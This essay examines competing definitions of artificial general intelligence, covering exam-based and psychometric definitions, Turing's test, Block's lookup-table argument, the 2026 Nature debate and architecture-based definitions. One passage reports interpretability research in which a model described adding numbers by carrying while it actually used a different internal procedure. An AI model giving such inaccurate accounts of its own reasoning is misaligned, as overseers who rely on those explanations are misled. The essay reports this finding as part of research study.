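These studies are serious evidence that a model's exam score is informative outside the exam, but they don't show that the score means the same as it would for a person. Suppose that three models score 50, 70 and 90 on an exam, and 10, 30 and 50 on the job that the exam is for. The correlation is perfect, but if people who score 90 on the exam usually score 85 on the job, an employer who treats the best model's 90 as a human 90 will overestimate its job score by 35 points. Correlations don't measure α, the level, so they can't rule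 out this error.

They also cover only the tests that researchers have run. If nobody has tested whether models can keep track of a legal case for six months, we don't know how that ability correlates with a bar exam score. The pattern among models also differs somewhat from the human one. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four groups of related abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but the data supported only the general factor and one combined group for knowledge and reading.

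Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills a model acquired from its training data. Gignac and Szodorai have proposed that "AGI" should refer to the pattern of positive correlations rather than to a human level of ability. On that definition, quite weak models could have AGI, which is not what most people want to forecast.

### Earlier versions of the test-passing definition

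Bringsjord's *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) traces the idea behind Huang's "if", that machines can be judged by human tests, to Allen Newell, a founder of AI research. In 1973 Newell complained that psychologists were studying separate pieces of the mind and never putting them together. He suggested, among other things, building a single program that could take a standard intelligence test, including reading the instructions for each part.

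In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) defined intelligence by test performance. In the first version of their definition, a system is intelligent if and only if it "excels at all established, validated tests of ...". They called the research programme Psychometric AI, and their robot, PERI, could solve the block puzzles from a well-known adult intelligence test.

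But they considered this first version inadequate because intelligence tests cover too little of what human minds can do. A brilliant musician, for example, might do poorly on academic tests. Their second version therefore included tests of every established kind of mental ability, such as mechanical skill and literary creativity. One of these asks people to list as many unusual uses for tin cans as possible. The second version also lowered the standard for each test to "at least solid performance."

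In the same year, Sanghi and Dowe presented a simple computer program that scored well on IQ tests. Besold and colleagues cite it as an example of a system built to do well on such tests that can't do much else. The program is a good counterexample to the idea that passing an IQ test makes a machine intelligent, but it doesn't refute Bringsjord and Schimanski's second definition, because it would have failed most of the other tests.

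In *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, Besold (2014) also objects to longer lists of tests. Only so many established tests exist at any given time, so an engineer could build a separate module for each one and a switch to choose between them. In an extreme case, a module could simply look up stored answers. Besold also compares a machine that passes every test to a person with savant syndrome, who has an extraordinary skill but may struggle with much of ordinary life. The scores would show how well the machine does the tested tasks, but its other abilities would remain uncertain.

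The point about modules is weaker against today's language models. The same model can answer questions on law, medicine and maths, and its developers didn't write a program for each exam. The point about untested tasks still applies.

Besold and colleagues doubt that passing human intelligence tests is either necessary or sufficient for intelligence. Passing a test is necessary if every intelligent system would pass it, and sufficient if every system that passes it is intelligent. An intelligent machine might fail because the test relies on human language or senses. Researchers who test animals use rewards instead of instructions for much the same reason. Some human measures also make no sense for machines. People with faster reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but a computer's speed doesn't show that it is intelligent.

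Passing every human test may not be enough to show that AGI has arrived, because a machine can be trained to the test and its scores may not mean what human scores mean. Test makers set the average human IQ at 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. A machine's IQ of 524 would be more than 28 standard deviations above average, far beyond anything in the human data that give the scale its meaning. Testers cannot make a new scale for machines either, because there is no natural population of machines to average over.

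A year earlier, Besold had been less doubtful that passing tests was necessary, writing that a human-level AI would eventually have to do well on psychometric tests. The two positions are compatible, because an alien kind of intelligence might fail our exams, but AGI is supposed to have the breadth and level of human thinking. A system that couldn't pass exams that people pass would lack some of that breadth, so passing the exams that don't need a body is a reasonable requirement for AGI.

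Huang's definition, though, requires that passing the tests be sufficient for AGI, which is much harder to defend. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop tests designed for AI instead. Researchers could also check more directly by taking tasks that an exam leaves out, such as handling a client's case over several months, and giving them to models and people with the same exam score. If the models did as well as the people across many such tasks, it would be much more reasonable to interpret their exam scores in the same way.

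## Whether behaviour alone can establish intelligence

Suppose test makers solved every problem with human tests, so that the questions covered everything people can do by exchanging text, no machine had seen them in advance, and a score meant the same for a machine as for a person. Would a machine that passed every test have to be intelligent?

Under a behavioural definition of AGI, passing every human test would show that AGI has arrived. Philosophers have argued about such definitions since 1950, mostly using imaginary machines as examples. In 2026 the argument appeared in the journal Nature, applied to machines that people use every day.

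### Turing's proposal

Turing thought "Can machines think?" was a bad question. If the answer depended on how people normally use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. *how and why chatgpt failed the turing test* (2023) quotes the passage where he replaces the question with one about his imitation game, now called the Turing test.

Turing didn't mean the game as a definition of thinking. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he declined to define thinking on BBC radio in 1952, and said that if he had to, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He also accepted that a thinking machine could lose the game. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine that thought in its own way might be just as bad at imitating people. This didn't trouble Turing, because he wanted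 passing to be sufficient for intelligence, not necessary.

Turing also expected many rounds of the game. In the broadcast, quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007), he said that the jury should sometimes be talking to a real man, so that it couldn't just answer "machine" every time. In 1950 he predicted that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. When GPT-4.5 played a character, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time.

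### Block's machine

Ned Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* makes the best-known argument against behavioural definitions of intelligence. Block uses "intelligent" to mean able to think or reason at all, rather than cleverer than other people.

Block first improved the definition he wanted to attack. Human judges are a weak point in Turing's test, because simple programs can fool them. ELIZA was one such program, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges might also reject a thinking machine because its style is too mechanical. Block argued that it would be silly if whether a machine thinks depended on how gullible people are.

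Block therefore removed the judges from his definition. In the improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". A system can't qualify through a lucky run of easy questions, because it must also be able to handle the questions that nobody asked. Block wrote "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, doesn't act intelligently but still has the capacity to. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

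He then described a machine that meets this definition. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. The replies might be the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine uses the list as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
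2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine Block imagines can respond sensibly to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man may play brilliantly, but anyone who learns his method will stop taking his moves as evidence of talent.

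Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine's processing lacks, beyond a certain "richness". He doesn't think he has to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better definition.

Block concludes that at least one way of producing sensible answers doesn't count as intelligence, but he doesn't require all intelligent systems to work alike. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument therefore counts against any purely behavioural definition, including Huang's, but gives little support to one that requires a machine to have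 humanlike parts.

### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. Consider a conversation of 5,000 characters, or about 900 words. With 26 letters and a space, the number of possible strings is

27^5,000 ≈ 10^7157

Nearly all of these are gibberish. But even if only one in 10^1000 were a sensible conversation, more than 10^6000 would remain, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

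Other estimates differ because their assumptions differ. Block got 10^1500 for an hour-long test of a hundred sentences. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott allowed longer messages and got about 10^17,500.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition should hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. This is a good reply to someone who offers a definition, but it doesn't help us judge a machine that exists.

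For real machines, the size of the table matters a great deal. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He estimated that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000, and the longest test that a memory can cover is

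seconds = log₂(bits of memory) / 17

Shieber assumed an unrealistically dense memory, with one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres across. Even at that density, a memory the size of the observable universe would run out after 37 seconds, and making its radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals would also take billions of years to cross a memory that large. A machine small enough to answer in time could manage about 27 seconds. With a radius of a mile and a more realistic storage density, it could manage less than six seconds.

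Language models run on ordinary computers and can hold a conversation for hours, so they can't be the kind of memorising machine Block described. They may have memorised particular answers, which is why contamination matters, but they must produce most of what they write in some other way.

Block suggests that programmers could shrink the table with tricks, such as limiting the vocabulary or letting Aunt Bertha ramble on without listening. McDermott answers that "one man's tricks are another man's trade." A program could store the judge's name instead of having a separate branch for every possible name, but this would barely shrink the table. Anyone who found tricks good enough to fit the table into a real computer would have solved many of the hard problems of AI, and the result would no longer be obviously stupid.

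### Proof and evidence

Two claims are easy to confuse in this debate:

- Passing guarantees intelligence, so nothing could possibly pass without being intelligent.
- Passing is good evidence of intelligence, so a machine that passes is probably intelligent.

Block's machine refutes the claim that passing a behavioural test guarantees intelligence. It hardly affects the claim that passing is evidence of intelligence, because no judge will ever encounter such a machine. Similarly, a fingerprint on a glass is good evidence of who held it, even though two people could conceivably have the same fingerprints.

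Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle. Passing the test can't prove intelligence with mathematical certainty, but it might give a statistical proof, with a tiny chance of error. Monkeys hitting keys at random could also produce an hour of sensible answers, but that is too unlikely to worry anyone. Once the laws of physics rule out memorising, Block's example no longer gives us a reason to doubt a machine that passes a reasonably long test. Shieber leaves open whether some other argument against the test might succeed.

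Shieber's argument depends on behaviour and also on a fact about the machine's insides, namely that its memory fits into the universe. That assumption is very safe, so in practice the argument is close to one from behaviour alone.

Turing probably meant his test only as evidence of intelligence. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the philosopher James Moor, who reads the game as an inductive test that gives good grounds to infer that a machine is intelligent. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot likewise hold that Turing needed his claim to be true only in the actual world.

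### Whether the table is really stupid

McDermott doesn't think it is obvious that Block's machine is unintelligent, though everyone so far has agreed that it is. Suppose that scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would for an hour, and that this program thinks. Programmers often speed up software by replacing a loop with a longer list of instructions. If they kept doing this to the Aunt Bertha program until it had a separate instruction for every possible conversation, they would end up with Block's table. The program's answers would be the same at every stage, and McDermott asks at what point it would stop being intelligent.

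McDermott also thinks people dismiss the table because they picture a clerk looking things up. The clerk understands nothing, but McDermott thinks we should compare Aunt Bertha with the whole table.

This makes Block's verdict less certain, but I don't think it overturns the verdict. Many small changes can add up to a big one, even if no single change seems to matter. And the thinking may happen while the table is being made. McDermott himself says a table written by human actors would only relay the actors' thoughts. He considers his own method different because it rewrites the program mechanically. But to fill in the table, the programmers have to work out what the model would say in every conversation, which looks a lot like running the model and recording its answers.

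A defender of behavioural definitions can instead agree that the machine is stupid but argue that a wider test of behaviour would show this without our having to look inside. The machine can't describe an object held up in front of it or comment on this morning's news, whereas people constantly connect their words with what they see and do.

Block replies that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. He also argues that the senses can distinguish only so much detail, so a robot could see, hear or feel only finitely many things in an hour. Programmers could therefore, in principle, write a table that would make the robot act sensibly in every situation. If so, the objection works against typed tests but not against the argument in general. McDermott points out that such a table would have to include a great deal, since even a jet flying overhead might call for a comment. It is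 hard to have a reliable intuition about a machine like that.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers so good that they think he speaks the language. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the man runs one and still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle goes much further than Block, who objects to a trivial kind of program and thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. McDermott replies that Searle treats one part of a system as the whole. A single brain cell doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle's conclusion would apply to every digital computer, whatever it did, so his argument can't help us tell an intelligent program from an unintelligent one.

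### The dispute in Nature

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence, which they informally define as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning. They say we infer that other people understand from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. They accept that no single test is decisive, but say the evidence adds up. This is an inference to the best explanation. Intelligence best explains why a person can do so many different things, and they think it also best explains why a language model can.

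In the essay, Johnson describes three ascending levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert abilities such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four academics say that models have reached the first two levels and that few people ever reach the third.

They also answer ten objections, with mixed success. One common objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine their training text and so must fail on anything really new. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) wrote that there was no evidence the models could produce original proofs. That is now clearly wrong, because AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Another contributor noted that it is hard to say what counts as going beyond the training data, since almost any new input differs from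 it in some way.

Critics also say that models have no internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This test is too weak, because Block's table of stored conversations could answer such questions as well as anyone. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro cites better evidence. Researchers have looked inside language models and found representations of the world and circuits that carry out recognisable algorithms, neither of which Block's table would contain.

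The four academics discuss the lack of a body using two examples, Stephen Hawking and an imaginary alien who talks to us by radio. We would call both intelligent, so they think requiring movement shows a bias towards humans. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that their own definition is about what humans can do. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, the alien doesn't meet that definition.

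Chen and colleagues compare a model that acts only on request to the Oracle of Delphi, which people would consider intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, another contributor to Daily Nous, found this argument hasty because he thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. An oracle is enough if we want something to consult, but not for AGI in Gubrud's original sense, which had to be able to replace people in jobs such as running a mine or flying a plane.

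Two further answers concern mistakes and learning:

- **Mistakes.** Models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them with confidence. A contributor to Daily Nous replied that an expert can at least tell you roughly where they might be wrong. That is a reasonable demand, and researchers can test whether models meet it by comparing their stated confidence with their actual errors.
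- **Learning.** Children need far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who reached the same level in one. This works for a behavioural definition, which is about what a system can do now. It fails for a learning-based definition, which measures exactly the difference that they set aside.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature, and Marcus published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that high scores on well-known tests don't establish that competence. They also say that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, for example, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that had people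 in them from photographs that didn't. The pigeons succeeded even with new pictures, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

Their main experimental evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models' ratings often agreed with people's, but when the evidence was limited or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident answer.

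This is a good reason not to rely on the ratings alone. But confidence is also behaviour, so a test that scored it would have revealed the difference. More tests would also show what the pigeons can't do. Neither example shows that a system could match people on every possible test without being intelligent. Block's machine, which nobody can build, is meant to show that.

Marcus and his co-authors also say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and become unreliable outside familiar tests. These are claims about behaviour too, and new tests can settle them. They also played down AI's solutions to open problems posed by Erdős, partly on the grounds that some may have stayed open only because few people had worked on them. But that explanation doesn't apply to the famous problems AI has solved since.

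### How a system was made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a different objection in the discussion on Daily Nous. He first raised Block's point that a large enough lookup table could pass without being intelligent. This refutes the definition that Chen and colleagues start from, if they mean it strictly, but not their inference from the evidence. Maudlin then argued that the inference ignores what we know about where the answers come from. A person's good answers come from a human brain, while a computer's come from a machine that engineers built to produce such answers. He compared this to the way a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if you know that someone has been filling the shops with convincing fakes.

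Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be strong evidence in one case and weak in another. Suppose that half the students in a class know the subject, and that those who do have a 90% chance of passing the exam. In a supervised hall, the others have a 5% chance. At home, with their phones, they have an 80% chance. The probability that a student who passed knows the subject is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 95% in the hall, and

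0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53% at home.

The two students may have written exactly the same answers, but one could more easily have passed without knowing the subject. For a machine, we likewise need to know how likely an unintelligent system would be to pass. Training it on the test questions would make that quite likely. But no system can memorise every possible conversation, or copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Maudlin's point should therefore make us much more careful about inferring intelligence from a bar exam than from new research results.

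He needs some other way for an unintelligent machine to do so well. He suggests language models, as evidence that an unintelligent system can give good answers and still be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he had to show.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects that we know how language models work, because engineers designed them to predict text, but we don't fully understand how the human mind works. He thinks the models' known mechanism explains what they do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent. For people's intelligent behaviour, we have no explanation other than intelligence. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

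Engineers trained the model to predict text, but knowing this tells us little about how it does so. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who survived and had children, but this doesn't explain how a mathematician finds a proof, or show that she does it without thinking. Bergen told Johnson that we still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities arose.

Vannacci's standard would also be impossible to meet. Every machine's behaviour can be fully explained by its mechanism, even if nobody has worked out the explanation, and the same is presumably true of a brain. If such an explanation ruled out intelligence, no machine could be intelligent, and presumably no person could be either.

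Gilestro proposes a fairer rule for sceptics. They should say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and that evidence should be testable and also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Vannacci's standard fails this rule because no possible machine could meet it. Maudlin's position could pass. When another contributor asked him whether good enough answers could ever persuade him that a machine was intelligent, he said that answers alone could not. This leaves open whether he could be persuaded by what researchers find inside the machine, but he would have to say what they should look for.

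### The claim that AGI arrived with language models

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford had gone further than Chen and colleagues in a 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the language models of the time were the first true examples of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for all kinds of calculation.

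Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, explains why Agüera y Arcas thinks language made AI more general. A chess program learns only chess, but a system that has to predict the next word in any text must learn grammar and a great deal about the world, because the text might be about chemistry or a court case. People can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In people, by contrast, language is a separate ability, and some patients with brain damage lose it but can still do maths or play chess.

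Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate matters. A pocket calculator outperforms people, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models were already general, even though they were barely articulate. He is right that large language models are general, because no earlier kind of AI could handle such a range of questions nearly as well as GPT-4.

But AGI is supposed to match the level of human thinking as well as its breadth, and GPT-4 fell short of that level in several of the exams described earlier. The comparison with ENIAC is also incomplete. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can carry out any calculation that a faster one can, but nobody has shown that a language model from 2023, given unlimited time, could do whatever a person can. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing, who worked out this idea of universality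 for computers, would have applied it to intelligence.

Other researchers told Musser that even the models of September 2026 don't qualify as AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet and would learn much more from much less. Goertzel had been using GPT-6 Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster. That alone doesn't disqualify it, because AGI only has to match people. He also said that it lacked a creative spark, which would count against it if people can do creative work that it can't.

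## Definitions by how a mind is built

Maudlin said that good answers alone could never persuade him that a machine was intelligent. Anyone who agrees needs some idea of what to look for inside the machine. An architectural definition of AGI specifies this, requiring certain parts or processes as well as certain abilities. It might require a separate memory for past events, a model of the world that the system uses to plan, or something much closer to a copy of the brain.

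Huang was only partly right in thinking that engineers couldn't aim at such a definition because scientists disagree about how minds work. Researchers have been turning theories of the mind into working programs since the 1950s, and an engineer could pick one and build to it. But people who hold other theories would deny that the result was AGI.

### Three senses of "works like a human mind"

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. As *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the computational level covers the system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic level covers the procedure the system follows and how it represents information. The implementation level covers the hardware or software that carries out the procedure.

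Suppose two people each put a pile of index cards in alphabetical order. One inserts each card into its place in a growing row. The other sorts each half of the pile and then merges the halves. They do the same job at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A laptop following one of these procedures would differ only in implementation from the person who used the same procedure.

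A machine that resembles a mind only at the computational level gives the same answers as a person, which is enough to satisfy a behavioural definition. Most architectural definitions concern the algorithmic level, so they require a machine to reach its answers in roughly the way people do. A definition at the implementation level might require neurons, or something that works very much like them, and would probably exclude every existing computer.

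*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some cognitive scientists want to split the algorithmic level into the procedures and the fixed machinery that runs them. It adds that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) objects that the implementation level combines three different things: a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, the functions of a living organism, and its contact with its surroundings. Someone who thinks that AGI needs "the right material" should therefore say which of these they mean.

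Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI research into five types by what each counts as intelligence. The last column of the table shows how a language model that passes every written exam would probably do under each type, a case Wang doesn't discuss.

| Type | What makes a system intelligent | Example | Would the exam-passing model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
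| Structure | It resembles the brain | Brain simulations | No |
| Behaviour | It behaves like a person | The Turing test | Only if it hides its superhuman knowledge |
| Capability | It solves hard problems | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Yes |
| Function | It has a set of mental abilities | Lists that include memory or reasoning | It depends on the list |
| Principle | It follows a general rule, such as rationality | Wang's own system, NARS | It depends on the rule |

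Architectural definitions belong mostly to the structure type, and sometimes to the function type. If a list of functions includes memory, one researcher may test whether the system remembers things, while another may look for a component that stores them. Wang reports little consensus on which aspects of the brain an AI has to copy, and no agreement on the list of functions. He requires an intelligent system to keep adapting even though it never has enough knowledge, time or memory. A model that stops learning when its training ends would not meet this requirement, however many exams it passed.

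### Why people's test scores go together

Scientists disagree even about the "general" in general intelligence. The oldest explanation of why people's test scores correlate is the g factor (*g*), which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Its supporters can point out that general factors calculated from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, a result Krakauer cites. But van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) complain in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a century of research hasn't settled what *g* is. It could be brain size, working memory, mental speed or something else.

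They compare two ways of reading such a factor. If several cheap thermometers rise and fall together, that is because temperature really exists and affects them all. An economic index also summarises many numbers, but the index doesn't cause them. Van der Maas thinks *g* is more like the index. In his theory, called mutualism, abilities strengthen one another as a child grows. A larger vocabulary, for example, makes it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn new words. He borrowed the mathematics from models of species that help each other in an ecosystem. For two abilities, x₁ and x₂, it gives

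growth of x₁ = a × x₁ × (1 − x₁/K₁) + a × M × x₁ × x₂/K₁

and the same for x₂ with the numbers swapped. Here a is the speed of growth, K₁ is the level that x₁ would reach alone, and M is the strength of the help it gets from x₂. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂.

Suppose M is 0.25 and a child's vocabulary and reasoning would each reach 100 alone. Together, each reaches about 133. A second child, whose vocabulary would reach 120 alone, ends up with about 155 for vocabulary and 139 for reasoning, although her limit for reasoning is the same as the first child's. If the two limits vary equally and independently among children, the final abilities have a correlation of 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.47. That is within the usual human range, even though the model contains no general ability.

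This shows only that mutualism could produce the pattern. One study followed 160 primary-school children in China and concluded that two of their abilities, learning associations and solving new problems, reinforced each other over time. A later reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes this conclusion. Critics also object that the general factor is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to reinforce each other. Van der Maas rejects the premise of that objection.

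Kovacs and Conway (2019) offer a third explanation, process overlap theory. Most mental tests require people to stay focused and keep track of what they are doing. These processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who is bad at them will do badly on verbal and spatial tests alike. No single process has to be involved in every test, so this theory doesn't include a general ability either. It does explain why scores on different tests correlate less among people with high ability, which a simple version of *g* doesn't predict. These processes rarely limit those people, so their scores depend more on their particular strengths.

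The three explanations may all be partly right. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a study of intellectual development, concludes that each would need changes. In its data, attention and control were important in some phases of childhood, but reasoning and relating ideas were the main bottlenecks in others.

It is hard to say whether a language model that passes the tests would qualify under any of these theories. If *g* is a real quantity in the brain, nobody can look for it in a machine until someone finds out what it is. The strong correlations between models' scores don't help, because they describe differences between models. Van der Maas and colleagues make a similar point about people, warning that a single factor in test scores doesn't imply a single intelligence module in the brain. Under mutualism, a model might qualify if learning one skill during training helped it learn others. Developers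 could test this by, for example, training a model without any computer code and checking whether it was worse at maths. Under process overlap theory, a model would need its own version of the processes that keep people on task.

But these theories were meant to explain why some people score higher than others, not how a mind works. Practice may explain why one person plays chess better than another, for example, but not how either of them chooses a move. Even if psychologists agreed about *g*, engineers would still need a description of the mind's working parts.

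### What the working parts are

The closest thing to an agreed description is the Common Model of Cognition, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published in 2017. It grew out of a comparison of existing cognitive architectures, which are computer programs that embody a theory of the whole mind. The best known are ACT-R and Soar. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes ACT-R as designed to model human behaviour and Soar as only inspired by it. But Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that people have also used ACT-R for real-world agents and Soar for modelling human behaviour.

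The Common Model has five modules: perception, movement, working memory and two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds know-how in the form of rules about what to do when. The modules work in a repeating cycle. Someone adding 36 and 59 on paper might go through it like this:

1. Perception puts the two numbers into working memory.
2. The contents of working memory match a rule in procedural memory, which is to start with the right-hand column.
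3. The rule triggers a search of declarative memory, which returns the fact that 6 + 9 = 15.
4. With 15 now in working memory, other rules match. The person writes 5, carries 1 and moves on to the next column.

*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) describes the model as validated by large-scale neuroscience data, which is a good reason to take it seriously as an account of the human mind. But *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) calls it simplistic and says it adds little to older models beyond separating facts from know-how.

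A language model on its own fits this blueprint poorly. The text of the current conversation works somewhat like working memory, but the model's facts and know-how are mixed together in the same billions of numbers, and it has no module for movement. Developers could bring the whole system closer by adding files for storing facts, a camera and a robot body. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) argues that language models can't overcome their shortcomings without radical changes to their architecture. But the paper presents this view as an intuition, and it describes a rival system that Goertzel helped design to have all the required parts.

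Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a different set of parts in 2022. The central part is a world model, which predicts the results of actions the system might take. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee through a closed door. One module proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores how bad those results would be. The world model might predict that the coffee will spill, but it doesn't try to predict the shape of the puddle. The system adjusts the plan until the score is low, and only then moves. LeCun's design also has modules for perception and short-term memory, and one that sets up the others for each task.

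LeCun doesn't think language models have what this design requires. A language model that passed every exam could surely predict that a tilted cup spills, but it would have no separate world model or cost module. Whether it counts as AGI depends on whether the definition requires those separate components or only the ability to predict and plan.

The brain also seems to separate language from reasoning, since some patients who lose language can still do maths. In brain scans by Evelina Fedorenko and others, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little to sums. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation. They would therefore fail a definition of AGI that required one.

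That would be an odd requirement, though. The patients show only that a mind can reason without language, so a mind that uses the same machinery for both may still really be reasoning.

Other researchers would add requirements that appear in neither blueprint. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) attributes humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, to four things besides language: invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. Pothos and Widdows think chatbots lack only a body and, apparently, self-awareness. The Common Model gives a system senses and movement but has no module for self-awareness, so a machine could satisfy the model without meeting all their requirements.

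### What researchers have found inside language models

A language model follows a procedure that it learned in training, not one that a person wrote. For years, researchers knew much more about the training than about the procedure it produced. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes how newer methods let them study the representations and algorithms inside the trained model, which are what most architectural definitions of AGI are about.

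Some of the clearest examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how the model reached its answers, then checked their account by changing its internal activity. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then got from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model picked out possible words to end on. It took intermediate steps and planned a little way ahead, although its developers had built no separate module for either.

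The same model added 36 and 59 by combining two pathways. One estimated the sum while the other worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. We would expect the same answer and explanation from a person who had used that method, but the model had used a different procedure.

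These findings count against the idea that language models only retrieve stored text, and against the assumption that a model that gives the same answers as people must reach them the same way. They come from one small model, and the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Today's models are far stronger and can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they may well do sums differently.

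*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) cites research in which learning to predict human text made models' internal representations more similar to those in human brains. Models can therefore resemble people in how they represent words but not in how they add. An architectural definition would have to specify which resemblances count.

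### Whether a definition should require the parts

Knowing a system's procedure helps us predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose two programs can add any pair of numbers from 0 to 99. One stores all 10,000 answers, and the other adds column by column and carries. Both would get the same marks on any test of these sums, but only the second could add three-digit numbers. Someone who inspected the programs could predict this without another test and explain why the first would fail. The same kind of knowledge would be very useful for judging whether a model that has passed the bar exam could handle a client's case for six months, which it has never done.

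This is a strong reason to examine a system's insides, but it doesn't show that the definition of AGI should mention them. Someone with a behavioural definition also wants to know whether the program can add three-digit numbers, and can use the same inspection to find out. The two kinds of definition disagree only about systems that would behave equally well in every situation, tested or not, but work differently inside. Block's table of conversations, which nobody can build, is one such system.

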